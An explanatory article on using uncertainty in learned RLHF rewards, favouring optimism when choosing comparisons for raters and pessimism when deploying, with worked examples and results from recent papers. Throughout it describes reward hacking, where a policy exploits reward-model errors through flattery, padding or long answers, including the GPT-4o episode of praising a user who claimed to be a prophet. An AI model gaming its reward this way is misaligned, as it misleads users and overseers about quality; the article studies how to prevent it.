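# Optimism when querying humans and pessimism when deploying: using uncertainty in learned rewards

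## What is a learned reward, and what does its uncertainty mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it where quality is easier to recognise than to define. For example, nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. People called raters make a limited number of these judgments, and a program called the reward model learns from them to predict how highly people would rate answers that nobody has rated. The system that produces the answers, usually a language model, is called the policy. Training adjusts the policy until its answers score well on the reward model.

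A reward model uses data to estimate how raters would judge an answer. The estimate is usually close if they have judged many similar answers, but it may be far off if they have judged few. Learning theorists recommend showing raters the answers whose scores are uncertain, because those judgments are the most informative, and avoiding such answers in deployment, because a high score may be a mistake.

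### From comparisons to a trained policy

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first teach a pretrained language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model, and finally they train the policy against the reward model's scores. OpenAI set this pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, using about 10,000 examples for the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the second and another 31,000 prompts for the third. Developers of leading models now go through many rounds, and they combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is still the main method for training on preferences.

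In a comparison, the policy samples two answers to a prompt, and a rater chooses one. Some interfaces also let the rater record how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, so both may be wrong.

To turn wins and losses into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer y a reward r(y) and makes the chance of a win depend on the gap between two rewards:

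P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's lead increases.

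The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which complicates measuring how uncertain a single score is.

In the last step the policy π learns to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), and training with it goes by the name of KL regularization. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It equals zero when the two models behave identically and becomes large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would rarely give. The weight β sets the price of moving away. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still relied on this penalty in 2026.

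*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this problem, in which the best policy assigns each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β). A two-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7 when β is 1, and by about 55 when β is 0.5. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

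A reward model is also useful without further training. In Best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score.

### Reward hacking

Both procedures search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. The harder they search, the larger the share of the answers they find that may owe their scores to the model's errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual term, reward hacking, for when a policy exploits errors in the reward model and scores highly without getting better. It lists flattery and padded answers among the known forms.

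Lambert writes that in such a run, the score on the reward model typically keeps climbing, while quality by an independent standard rises for a time and then falls. He reproduces a 2022 test by Anthropic researchers, who split a set of comparisons into halves, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model while tracking its score on the second. Gains on the first model carried over to the second until about 150,000 training samples, but not beyond. The test is good at exposing errors caused by chance in a limited sample, but much weaker at exposing errors that the raters introduce, because their habits of judgment are present in both halves.

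An episode from April 2025 may be an example of that harder kind. After an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a user told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied with admiration. Lambert notes that comparisons can reinforce such behaviour when raters value support and confidence too much and accuracy too little. In that case, a reward model that scores flattery highly may be predicting its raters' preferences quite well.

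### Where the data come from

Developers can gather comparisons offline or online. Offline, they collect a dataset once and then learn whatever they can from it. Online, they go back to the raters during training with answers from the current policy. (Some authors use "online" more loosely. For Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, it means that the policy generates fresh answers during training, even if only a fixed reward model scores them and no rater sees them.)

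Learning offline is sometimes the only choice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot test a possibly unsafe controller on the road, so it has to learn from logs of human driving. The difficulty is then coverage, or whether the data include the kind of behaviour that a good policy would show. For example, logs of careful drivers contain few recoveries from a skid.

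For language models, coverage is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of the probability that a policy gives an answer to the probability of that answer in the data. If a good policy would give some answer 20% of the time and the data contain it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is at least 200. If the data never contain it, the ratio is infinite, and the learner can use the comparisons to learn about that answer only through its resemblance to other answers.

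Song and colleagues distinguish global coverage, which requires a bounded ratio for every possible policy, from local coverage, which requires it only for policies within a given KL distance of the starting model. They prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy within that distance. Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons need global coverage. Even with the penalty, the local ratio can be very large, because a policy within a modest average KL distance of the starting model can still give a few answers far more often than that model did.

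Fresh comparisons improve coverage even if nobody selects them for their uncertainty. Passive exploration means showing raters ordinary samples from the current policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, using a simplified setting with Bradley-Terry raters. Each sufficiently large batch of comparisons moves the policy closer to the best one, so its next samples cover the best policy's answers better. They find that cutting the target error from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed by a learner that samples from its current policy. For learners confined to samples from the starting model, their lower bound on the number of comparisons rises a hundredfold for the same improvement.

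### Two kinds of not knowing

A reward model's prediction of which of two answers a rater will prefer can be uncertain because the model has had too little training data or because raters disagree. If raters split evenly over two competent poems, a thousand more votes would measure the split more precisely but make the next vote no easier to predict. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it.

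The difference matters to anyone who pays for judgments. *AERO* (2026), a method that uses disagreement among models to decide which comparisons need labels, filters out pairs that look merely ambiguous. It does this because overall uncertainty in noisy preference data may be high even when the epistemic part is low, and labels for such pairs teach little.

An ensemble can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It is a set of reward models that developers fit to the same task from different random starting points, sometimes on different resamplings of the data. The members give similar scores where comparisons are plentiful, but diverge where comparisons are scarce, because their scores then depend on where they started. If two members each give the first poem a 50% chance of winning, they agree, and all the uncertainty is noise. If one gives it 95% and the other 5%, the average is still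 50%, which has one bit of entropy (the standard measure of unpredictability), but each member's own prediction has only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the members and are the epistemic part.

For the reward itself the arithmetic is simpler. With K members, the estimate is the mean of their K scores and the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

r(y) = (1/K) Σ r_k(y), u(y) = √[ Σ (r_k(y) − r(y))² / (K − 1) ].

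*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such methods, explains why u can count as epistemic. The Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for noise in the rater's choice by treating the choice as random. It treats the reward behind the choice as a fixed number, so data could remove any uncertainty about it. This is an assumption about raters, and some researchers prefer to treat the reward as noisy too.

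The lack of a fixed zero causes a practical problem. Two ensemble members might rank every pair of answers identically, but if one scores everything ten points higher, their scores will still have a large standard deviation. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training term that pulls scores towards zero, and suggests that practitioners often overlook this step.

Uncertainty estimates from ensembles are rough. Training many full-sized models is expensive, so developers often share one large network and vary only a small part added to it. Hahami and colleagues put typical ensembles at 3 to 10 members, and they calculate that with five, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 71%. *RewardUQ* tested two kinds of ensemble against two other methods, one of which bases uncertainty on how far an answer's features lie outside the directions covered by the data. No method was best throughout,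 and the choice of method mattered less than the size of the underlying model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model. But these results concern accuracy on a standard set of comparisons. Training pushes a policy toward answers with unusually high scores, and an uncertainty estimate that works on ordinary answers could still fail on those.

### One example, four choices

From the mean and the standard deviation come two bounds. The upper confidence bound is r(y) + k · u(y) and the lower confidence bound is r(y) − k · u(y), where the multiplier k determines how much uncertainty counts. Take three answers to the same prompt, with k equal to 1:

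| Answer | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 6.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Choosing by the upper bound (optimism) selects B, as does choosing by the mean and ignoring uncertainty (greedy choice). Choosing by the lower bound (pessimism) selects A, whose mean is half a point lower than B's but which is much less likely to turn out far worse than expected. Choosing by uncertainty alone selects C. This would teach the reward model a lot about an answer that is probably poor, since even C's upper bound is below B's mean.

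The true difference between A and B is uncertain. The mean rewards imply a 62% probability that a rater would prefer B. Comparing one answer's upper bound with the other's lower bound, as *RewardUQ* does, gives a range of 12% to 95%. The choice of answer also depends on the multiplier, k. The pessimistic rule ranks A above B once k exceeds one third, whereas the optimistic rule switches from B to C only once k exceeds 3.5. When k is small enough, every rule except pure uncertainty-seeking makes the same choice as the greedy rule.

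A developer needs two such rules. The query rule decides which answers go to raters, and the deployment rule decides which answer or policy goes into use. Optimism suits querying because overestimating an answer's reward uses one comparison, and the rater's reply corrects the mistake. In deployment, an overestimate may never be corrected, and proofs support pessimism there under suitable assumptions about coverage.

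The example depends on how reliable the standard deviations and the raters' replies are. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, names two sources of error in reward models: the models may fail to generalise from the judgments they were given, and those judgments may be mistaken. Each source raises a question whose answer the theory tends to assume.

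*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty limits how wrong the learned reward can be. If so, using a lower bound on the reward protects against reward hacking. But if all the members of an ensemble share an error, they agree on it, so the lower bound does not correct for it.

Exploratory queries can make the learned reward less accurate if raters misjudge the answers. A Bradley-Terry rater is noisy but tends to prefer the better answer, so the estimate approaches the truth with enough comparisons. Real raters, however, may be misled into judging an answer to be better than it is. If B is such an answer, an optimistic rule selects it for rating, the raters approve of it, and its standard deviation shrinks around a score that is too high. Once B's lower bound rises above 5.5, a pessimistic rule also selects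 B.

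## Why should a deployed policy discount uncertain rewards?

Best-of-N sampling and policy training both search for high scores. Even if a reward model's errors are as often negative as positive, the search mostly finds answers the model has overestimated. Pessimism corrects for this to the extent that the uncertainty estimate is large where the errors are large.

### The highest score is usually too high

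Suppose the true rewards of N answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The scores then have standard deviation √(τ² + σ²). The highest of them lies, on average, M_N of these standard deviations above the mean, where M_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. M_N is about 1.5 for ten answers and 2.5 for a hundred, and for large N it approaches √(2 log N). Only a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead is real. The rest is error:

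average overestimate = M_N · σ² / √(τ² + σ²).

With a hundred answers and τ = σ = 1, the highest-scoring answer scores about 3.5 points above average, but its true quality is only 1.8 points above average. If σ rises to 2, its lead in score grows to 5.6 points while its lead in true quality shrinks to 1.1.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same formula for systems that test several changes and keep the one that measures best. It calls the bias the "optimizer's curse", a name from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. A rule that accepts only apparent improvements can add to the bias. For example, a single change that does harm of size e, measured with noise of standard deviation e, looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average.

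If all answers are equally uncertain, a discount lowers every score by the same amount and changes no choice. The top-scoring answer tends to be worse than its score indicates, but it is still the best bet. Discounts matter when some scores are noisier than others. If ten answers are equally good, but five have scores with an error standard deviation of 0.5 and five have scores with one of 2, one of the noisier five gets the highest score about 90% of the time.

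Equal, independent noise also cannot explain why quality eventually falls in reward hacking. In the formula above, the winner's true reward keeps rising with N, but more slowly than its score. Quality can fall if unfamiliar answers are both noisier and worse on average. A larger sample contains more of them, and eventually one has an error large enough to give it the highest score.

A decision chosen by optimising a model's predictions can fall far short of its predicted value even without random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless example with an accurate, calibrated model, randomised historical data and separate samples for fitting and evaluation. The model predicts that its recommended decision will do about as well as the best possible one, but the decision achieves nothing. The model was accurate on average over past data,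 but optimisation moved the decision to a region where the model was wrong.

An alternative to pessimism is to shrink each noisy score toward the average, then pick the highest. A statistician who knew the true distribution of rewards and errors could maximise the average reward this way, with no further discount. But nobody knows that distribution for all the answers a language model might give. A lower bound requires less knowledge, since it only has to lie below the true reward.

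### A greedy policy that more data cannot save

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this difference can decide whether learning succeeds. They describe each answer y by d numerical features, φ(y), and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(y) with unknown weights θ. They also assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner has a fixed set of n comparisons.

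Maximum likelihood gives estimated weights θ̂. A comparison carries information only about the features in which the two answers differ, so the estimate is accurate in directions that the comparisons often covered and may be far off in others. The learner therefore considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, and values each policy by the least favourable of them. For a policy with average features φ_π, this gives

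lower bound = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · √[(φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v)].

The matrix Σ records how much the compared answers differed in each direction. The factor f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The vector v holds the features of a reference answer, and the bound measures each policy against that reference because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

The pessimistic policy maximises this bound. If the bound is valid, the policy's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the best policy's lower bound. So the learner loses at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound. This gap shrinks as 1/√n if the data cover the features of the best policy, however poorly they cover bad policies. The greedy policy lacks this guarantee, because overestimating the value of any poorly covered policy can lead the learner to choose it.

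Zhu and colleagues show the difference with four answers. Two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against y2 |
| y2 | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 against y1, one against y3 |
| y3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one, against y2 |
| y4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The many comparisons of y1 with y2 reveal the second weight, but only the comparison of y2 with y3 gives any information about the first. Although y3 is one point better, a Bradley-Terry rater chooses y2 with probability 27%. If that happens, the fitted first weight is positive, y1 and y2 appear to be the best answers, and the greedy policy picks one of them. Either is at least a point worse than y4. Increasing n adds only comparisons of y1 with y2, so the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however large the dataset becomes.

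The pessimistic policy avoids this mistake. The reward of y1 depends on a weight that the learner estimated from one vote, and its interval never narrows. The best answer, y4, appears in no comparison, but it differs from y3 in the same way that y1 differs from y2, and the data cover that difference thoroughly. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval for y1 is about 100 times as wide as the one for y4. An answer that raters have never compared can therefore still have a reliable score.

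Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor over all problems with the same coverage. But their theorem assumes that the features are known and sufficient, which is doubtful for a large neural network. They note that their algorithm may not work directly with one, and they regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. With such a penalty, greedy choice can sometimes be enough.

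### How large should the discount be?

The theorem determines the discount only up to constants that are unknown in practice. Hahami and colleagues derive a specific value from the KL-penalised objective. They treat an answer's reward as a random variable with distribution p, for example from an ensemble, and ask what single number should replace it.

Imagine an opponent who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

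minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The solution gives more weight to low rewards: Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to one. For this Q, log(Q/p) equals −r/β − log Z, so the opponent's cost is −E_Q[r] − β log Z. Adding the expected reward E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves

pessimistic reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula reduces to

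pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

For the three answers introduced earlier, with β equal to 1, the results are:

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound (k = 1) | Pessimistic reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.875 |
| B | 6.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |

The ranking is the same as under the lower confidence bound, but this discount grows with the square of the uncertainty, so A loses almost nothing and C loses 4.5 points. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, a policy trained on the mean rewards produces B 1.6 times as often as A, while one trained on the pessimistic rewards produces A about 4 times as often as B. The pessimistic policy favors A as long as β is below 3.75.

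The same β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a weaker penalty brings a larger discount. This is reasonable because a policy that can move further from its starting model has more opportunity to find errors in the learned reward. Hahami and colleagues tie the two together for simplicity, but acknowledge that a developer might want to set them separately.

Three older rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases of the formula. It becomes the mean of the members' scores as β grows without limit, and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores are Gaussian, it becomes the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Developers used to tune that multiple by hand, but the formula sets it to 1/(2β).

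The Gaussian version can discount too much. Suppose eight members of an ensemble score an answer at 8 and two score it at 2. With β equal to 1, the exact formula and the Gaussian version both give about 3.6. With β equal to 0.5, the exact formula gives 2.8, but the Gaussian version gives 0.4, well below the lowest member's score of 2.

A derived discount also needs an accurate variance estimate, because a multiple fixed by theory, unlike a hand-tuned one, can't partly compensate for an ensemble that is consistently overconfident. Hahami and colleagues point out that reducing preferences to wins and losses makes overconfidence more likely, because it treats a 51% preference like a 99% one. Changing β cannot correct an error that the whole ensemble shares.

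### Caution in Best-of-N sampling

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests a discount that needs no ensemble. It adapts curiosity, a technique for making a reinforcement learner explore. In one version of curiosity, a network is trained to predict the output of a second, fixed network in situations the learner has already met. Its predictions are accurate there but poor in new situations, so the learner receives a bonus where the error is large. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the error from the reward, and call this caution.

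Their fixed network is the first ten layers of the reward model itself. The predictor is a smaller network that learns to reproduce the output of those layers, T(y), from up to 5,000 examples. These are the policy's own answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and need no human labels. At deployment, each candidate gets the score

r(y) − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

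where P(y) is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues put the rewards and the errors on a common scale before combining them.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and the main reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. The policy generated up to 512 answers per problem, which were graded only on correctness. Besides GSM8K, the tests used MATH-500, which has harder problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. The predictor had seen no examples from either of these two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

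| Selection rule | GSM8K: best N | N = 512 | MATH-500: best N | N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak, so it helped more than stopping the search early would have. When the fixed network used random weights instead of the reward model's layers, as in the original curiosity method, accuracy at N = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution, and no penalty strength improved on the reward model's peak. Larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error but led to somewhat worse selections, apparently because their error was also low on unfamiliar answers.

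Yu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the improvement, using a simplified linear model in which the learned reward is correct along some directions and arbitrarily wrong along the rest. Plain Best-of-N selects answers partly along the wrong directions. If the error varies as much as the true reward, this loses 29% of the achievable gain, no matter how many answers are sampled. With a suitable penalty, the lost share tends to zero as the number of samples grows.

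The BigBench-Hard results are harder to explain as a correction for uncertainty. A lower confidence bound adjusts the estimated reward, which makes sense only if the estimate is informative, though imprecise. Here, the answer with the highest reward among 512 was correct 1.7% of the time, whereas the most familiar-looking answer was correct 22.1% of the time. Using the reward made selection worse, since choosing by the reward and penalty together was half as accurate as choosing by the penalty alone. The same happened to a lesser extent on MATH-500. A developer without correct answers to check against would not know that the best weight for the reward was zero.

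The penalty may also have helped for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about rewards. The problems required the final answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues find that the penalty filters out answers without it. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Because the predictor learned from the policy's own samples, its error measures how unusual an answer is for that policy. This is only a proxy for how much rating data the reward model had on similar answers. The penalty would be small for an answer the policy gives often, even if raters had never judged anything like it.

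So the experiment is good evidence that avoiding unusual answers can keep a policy from hacking a weak reward model. It is weaker evidence that the prediction error measures epistemic uncertainty, and it does not show how much a stronger reward model would benefit.

### Pessimism during training

Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the policy already produces. Training can move a policy much further, so the discount has to remain reliable on answers that the starting model would almost never give. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid estimating uncertainty and change the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

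1. The starting policy produces 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest.
2. An update lowers the score of that answer relative to a typical answer from a reference policy.
3. The same update keeps the reward model's predictions close to the raters' choices in the original comparisons.

Lowering a high score that the comparisons support would make the reward model's predictions worse, so such a score stays mostly intact, while a score that the comparisons don't settle falls. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is among those the model can represent, Best-of-N with the resulting reward model performs nearly as well as Best-of-N with any other reward model whose selections the data cover.

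They tested PET on summarizing online posts, using billion-parameter models. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summary was better than a human's.

| Reward model | KL penalty in policy training | Win rate | KL distance from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

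Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to severe hacking, which PET prevented. PET's advantage over the usual combination of ordinary reward and KL penalty was only 0.6 points. The PET policy performed about as well as the usual one despite moving about twelve times as far from the reference policy, so distance alone is a poor measure of the risk of hacking. PET was clearly better on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 against 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty. A later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, adds that PET removes most of the reward model's bias toward long answers.

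Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It can also over-optimise. Earlier pessimistic versions need to know how likely each answer was under the process that generated the data, which developers often cannot know. For example, the public dataset UltraFeedback contains answers from many models, some of them proprietary. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between policies instead.

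Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. It then makes an answer's probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after a correction that puts them on the same scale. Suppose one policy gives two answers probabilities of 30% and 60%, and another gives them 25% and 5%. The second answer has the higher average, but PEPO makes the first five times as likely. To sample, PEPO draws an answer from one policy and is more likely to accept it the closer the lowest probability is to that policy's own. If the policies' probabilities differ widely, it rejects many draws before accepting one. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could then reply that it does not know.

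PEPO provably needs data covering only the policy it is compared with, whereas DPO needs data covering every policy. The proof applies to finite lists of prompts and answers, and the error bound grows with the number of possible answers, so it is little help in estimating how many comparisons a language model needs. In experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. On Llama-3-8B, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, and two earlier pessimistic methods won 70.7% and 69.7%. These tests used a faster approximation that applies the agreement rule to one word fragment at a time.

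Two or three policies were enough. For the 7-billion-parameter models, adding more made the results worse, because the policies trained on separate parts of the data, so each learned from less and made more errors. However, a small ensemble may fail to detect an error.

### What pessimism gives up

Pessimism also rejects good answers. In the running example, if the errors are independent and Gaussian, B is better than A with a probability of about 60%. A pessimistic rule still deploys A, because there is an 11% chance that B is more than two points worse. If the means are accurate, choosing A loses half a point on average. Pessimism is worthwhile where a bad answer does serious harm, or where B's mean is probably too high because a search selected B. For harmless tasks with a well-tested reward model, it may only make the results worse.

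Combining two forms of caution can hurt performance. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward reduced the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. They argue that the penalty excludes good policies just because they are far from the starting model. The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues is also limited, because it weakens when the data covers the best policy poorly. If the best answers have features that no comparison covers, a pessimistic policy may produce the best of the familiar answers instead.

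Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the stronger claim that caution in offline training can increase reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO, using three strengths of constraint to keep it close to the starting model, then trained each version further against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of hacking adds up the periods in which the learned reward, relative to its starting value, ran ahead of accuracy on GSM8K. This measure rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the constraint got stronger.

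The evidence for this is weak. Three results would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The gap between learned reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, so the totals depend on the exceptions. The setting for attachment also changed the penalty in the later training, so it is unclear which stage caused the difference. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that strong attachment makes a model's answers less varied and leaves the later training fewer ways to improve, but the variety they measured before that training was almost the same in all three versions.

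The better-supported drawback of pessimism is that it loses good answers that nobody has rated. The pessimistic rule rejects such an answer because its score is uncertain, and the score stays uncertain until raters judge that answer or others that share its features. With a fixed dataset, the loss is permanent because it gets no new ratings.

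## Why should queries to raters seek out uncertain answers?

A bad query usually wastes only one comparison, so a developer can risk showing raters answers that the deployment rule would reject. The alternative is to show raters whatever the policy happens to produce.

### When ordinary samples are not enough

Passive exploration leaves it to chance whether raters see good answers, and it can stall when those answers are rare. Suppose a policy gives a better kind of answer once in 10,000 samples. After 1,000 comparisons, which use 2,000 samples, there is an 82% chance that raters have never seen one. Meanwhile, training reinforces the best of the answers they did see, which can make the better kind even rarer.

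A weak KL penalty makes the missed opportunity larger. If β is 0.05 and one answer's reward is a point higher than all the others, the best policy multiplies that answer's odds by 485 million. It would give the answer 83% of the time even if the starting model gave it once in 100 million samples. But a learner that relies on chance to produce the answer will probably never find it.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a stall can be long even in a problem with only two answers, when a learner repeatedly applies DPO to fresh samples from its own policy. For any sufficiently small β, some starting model gives the learner a fixed chance of staying at least an eighth of a point below the best achievable objective for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) comparisons. That is about 260 comparisons when β is 0.02 and 134,000 when β is 0.01.

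This is consistent with the finding by Kim and colleagues that fresh samples quickly improve coverage. Their result requires sufficiently large batches, and a batch with none of the better answers cannot move the policy toward them. Passive exploration is efficient when the starting model already gives good answers fairly often. Xie and colleagues are more interested in answers beyond the model's usual range, such as new proofs, which people can often check more easily than write. A policy is unlikely to produce a new and correct proof by chance, so raters rarely see one.

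### Promising answers or informative comparisons?

There are two common ways to choose queries deliberately. One is optimism, which means picking answers that might be very good. The other is information-seeking, which means picking the comparison whose outcome would teach the reward model most, whether or not the answers are good. Researchers often call both "exploration", but they can lead to different choices of answers.

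To see this, add an answer D to the three in the running example, with the same mean and standard deviation as C. The four answers then have these estimates: A is 6 ± 0.5, B is 6.5 ± 2, and C and D are both 3 ± 3. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the possible comparisons look like this:

| Comparison | Mean reward gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Standard deviation of the predicted chance of winning |
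|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 31 points |
| A and C (or D) | 3 | 3.0 | 28 points |
| B and C (or D) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 30 points |
| C and D | 0 | 4.2 | 40 points |

Under optimism, raters compare B with A, because these answers have the highest upper bounds. Under information-seeking, they compare C with D, because the reward model's prediction of the winner is most uncertain for that pair. But C and D are probably both poor, so the result is unlikely to change which answer the developer deploys.

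The last two columns also rank some comparisons differently. The gap between B and C is more uncertain than the gap between A and B, but B will probably beat C, so the outcome is slightly easier to predict. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build a query rule on this idea. They would query a pair whose reward gap lies between −0.5 and 1 rather than one whose gap lies between 2 and 10, because the second gap is known much less precisely but its winner is already clear. Their rule divides the uncertainty of each gap by the size of the gap and chooses queries to make the largest ratio as small as possible.

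The better rule depends on what the comparisons are for. Zhao and Jun want the reward model to predict the winner of every pair, and they object that a model could identify the best answer while confusing the second and third. But a pessimistic policy mainly needs data about the best answers, as the theorem by Zhu and colleagues shows, and optimism gathers that data more directly. Settling every pair can also take many comparisons. If two answers differ by 0.1 points, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, so identifying it with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 comparisons, even though choosing the wrong one would lose only 0.1 points.

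### How XPO makes a policy optimistic

Optimism is useful because either the learner finds a good answer or the raters correct its estimate. But computing an upper bound for every answer a language model might give is impractical. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which Xie and colleagues introduced in May 2024, is optimistic without computing any bounds.

It builds on DPO. The best policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β), which implies that

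β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V,

where V is the highest value that any policy can achieve on the KL-penalised objective. A policy's probabilities therefore imply a set of reward differences, and DPO adjusts the probabilities until these differences fit the raters' choices. XPO adds one term and minimises

DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ),

where the sum is over answers ỹ sampled from the starting model, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The extra term rewards the policy for making these familiar answers less likely.

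Rearranging the first formula shows why this amounts to optimism: V = r(ỹ) − β · log(π(ỹ) / π_ref(ỹ)). For a given reward r(ỹ), a lower probability for the familiar answer implies a higher V, so there must be a better answer elsewhere. Suppose the starting model gives a familiar answer 99% of the time and an unfamiliar one 1% of the time, β is 1, and the familiar answer has a reward of 0. If the policy gives each answer half the time, the unfamiliar one has an implied reward of 4.6 and V is 0.7. If the policy gives the unfamiliar answer 90% of the time, these rise to 6.8 and 2.3. Without comparisons that involve the unfamiliar answer, nothing in the DPO loss opposes this shift. Once raters have rejected the unfamiliar answer often enough, the DPO loss outweighs the bonus.

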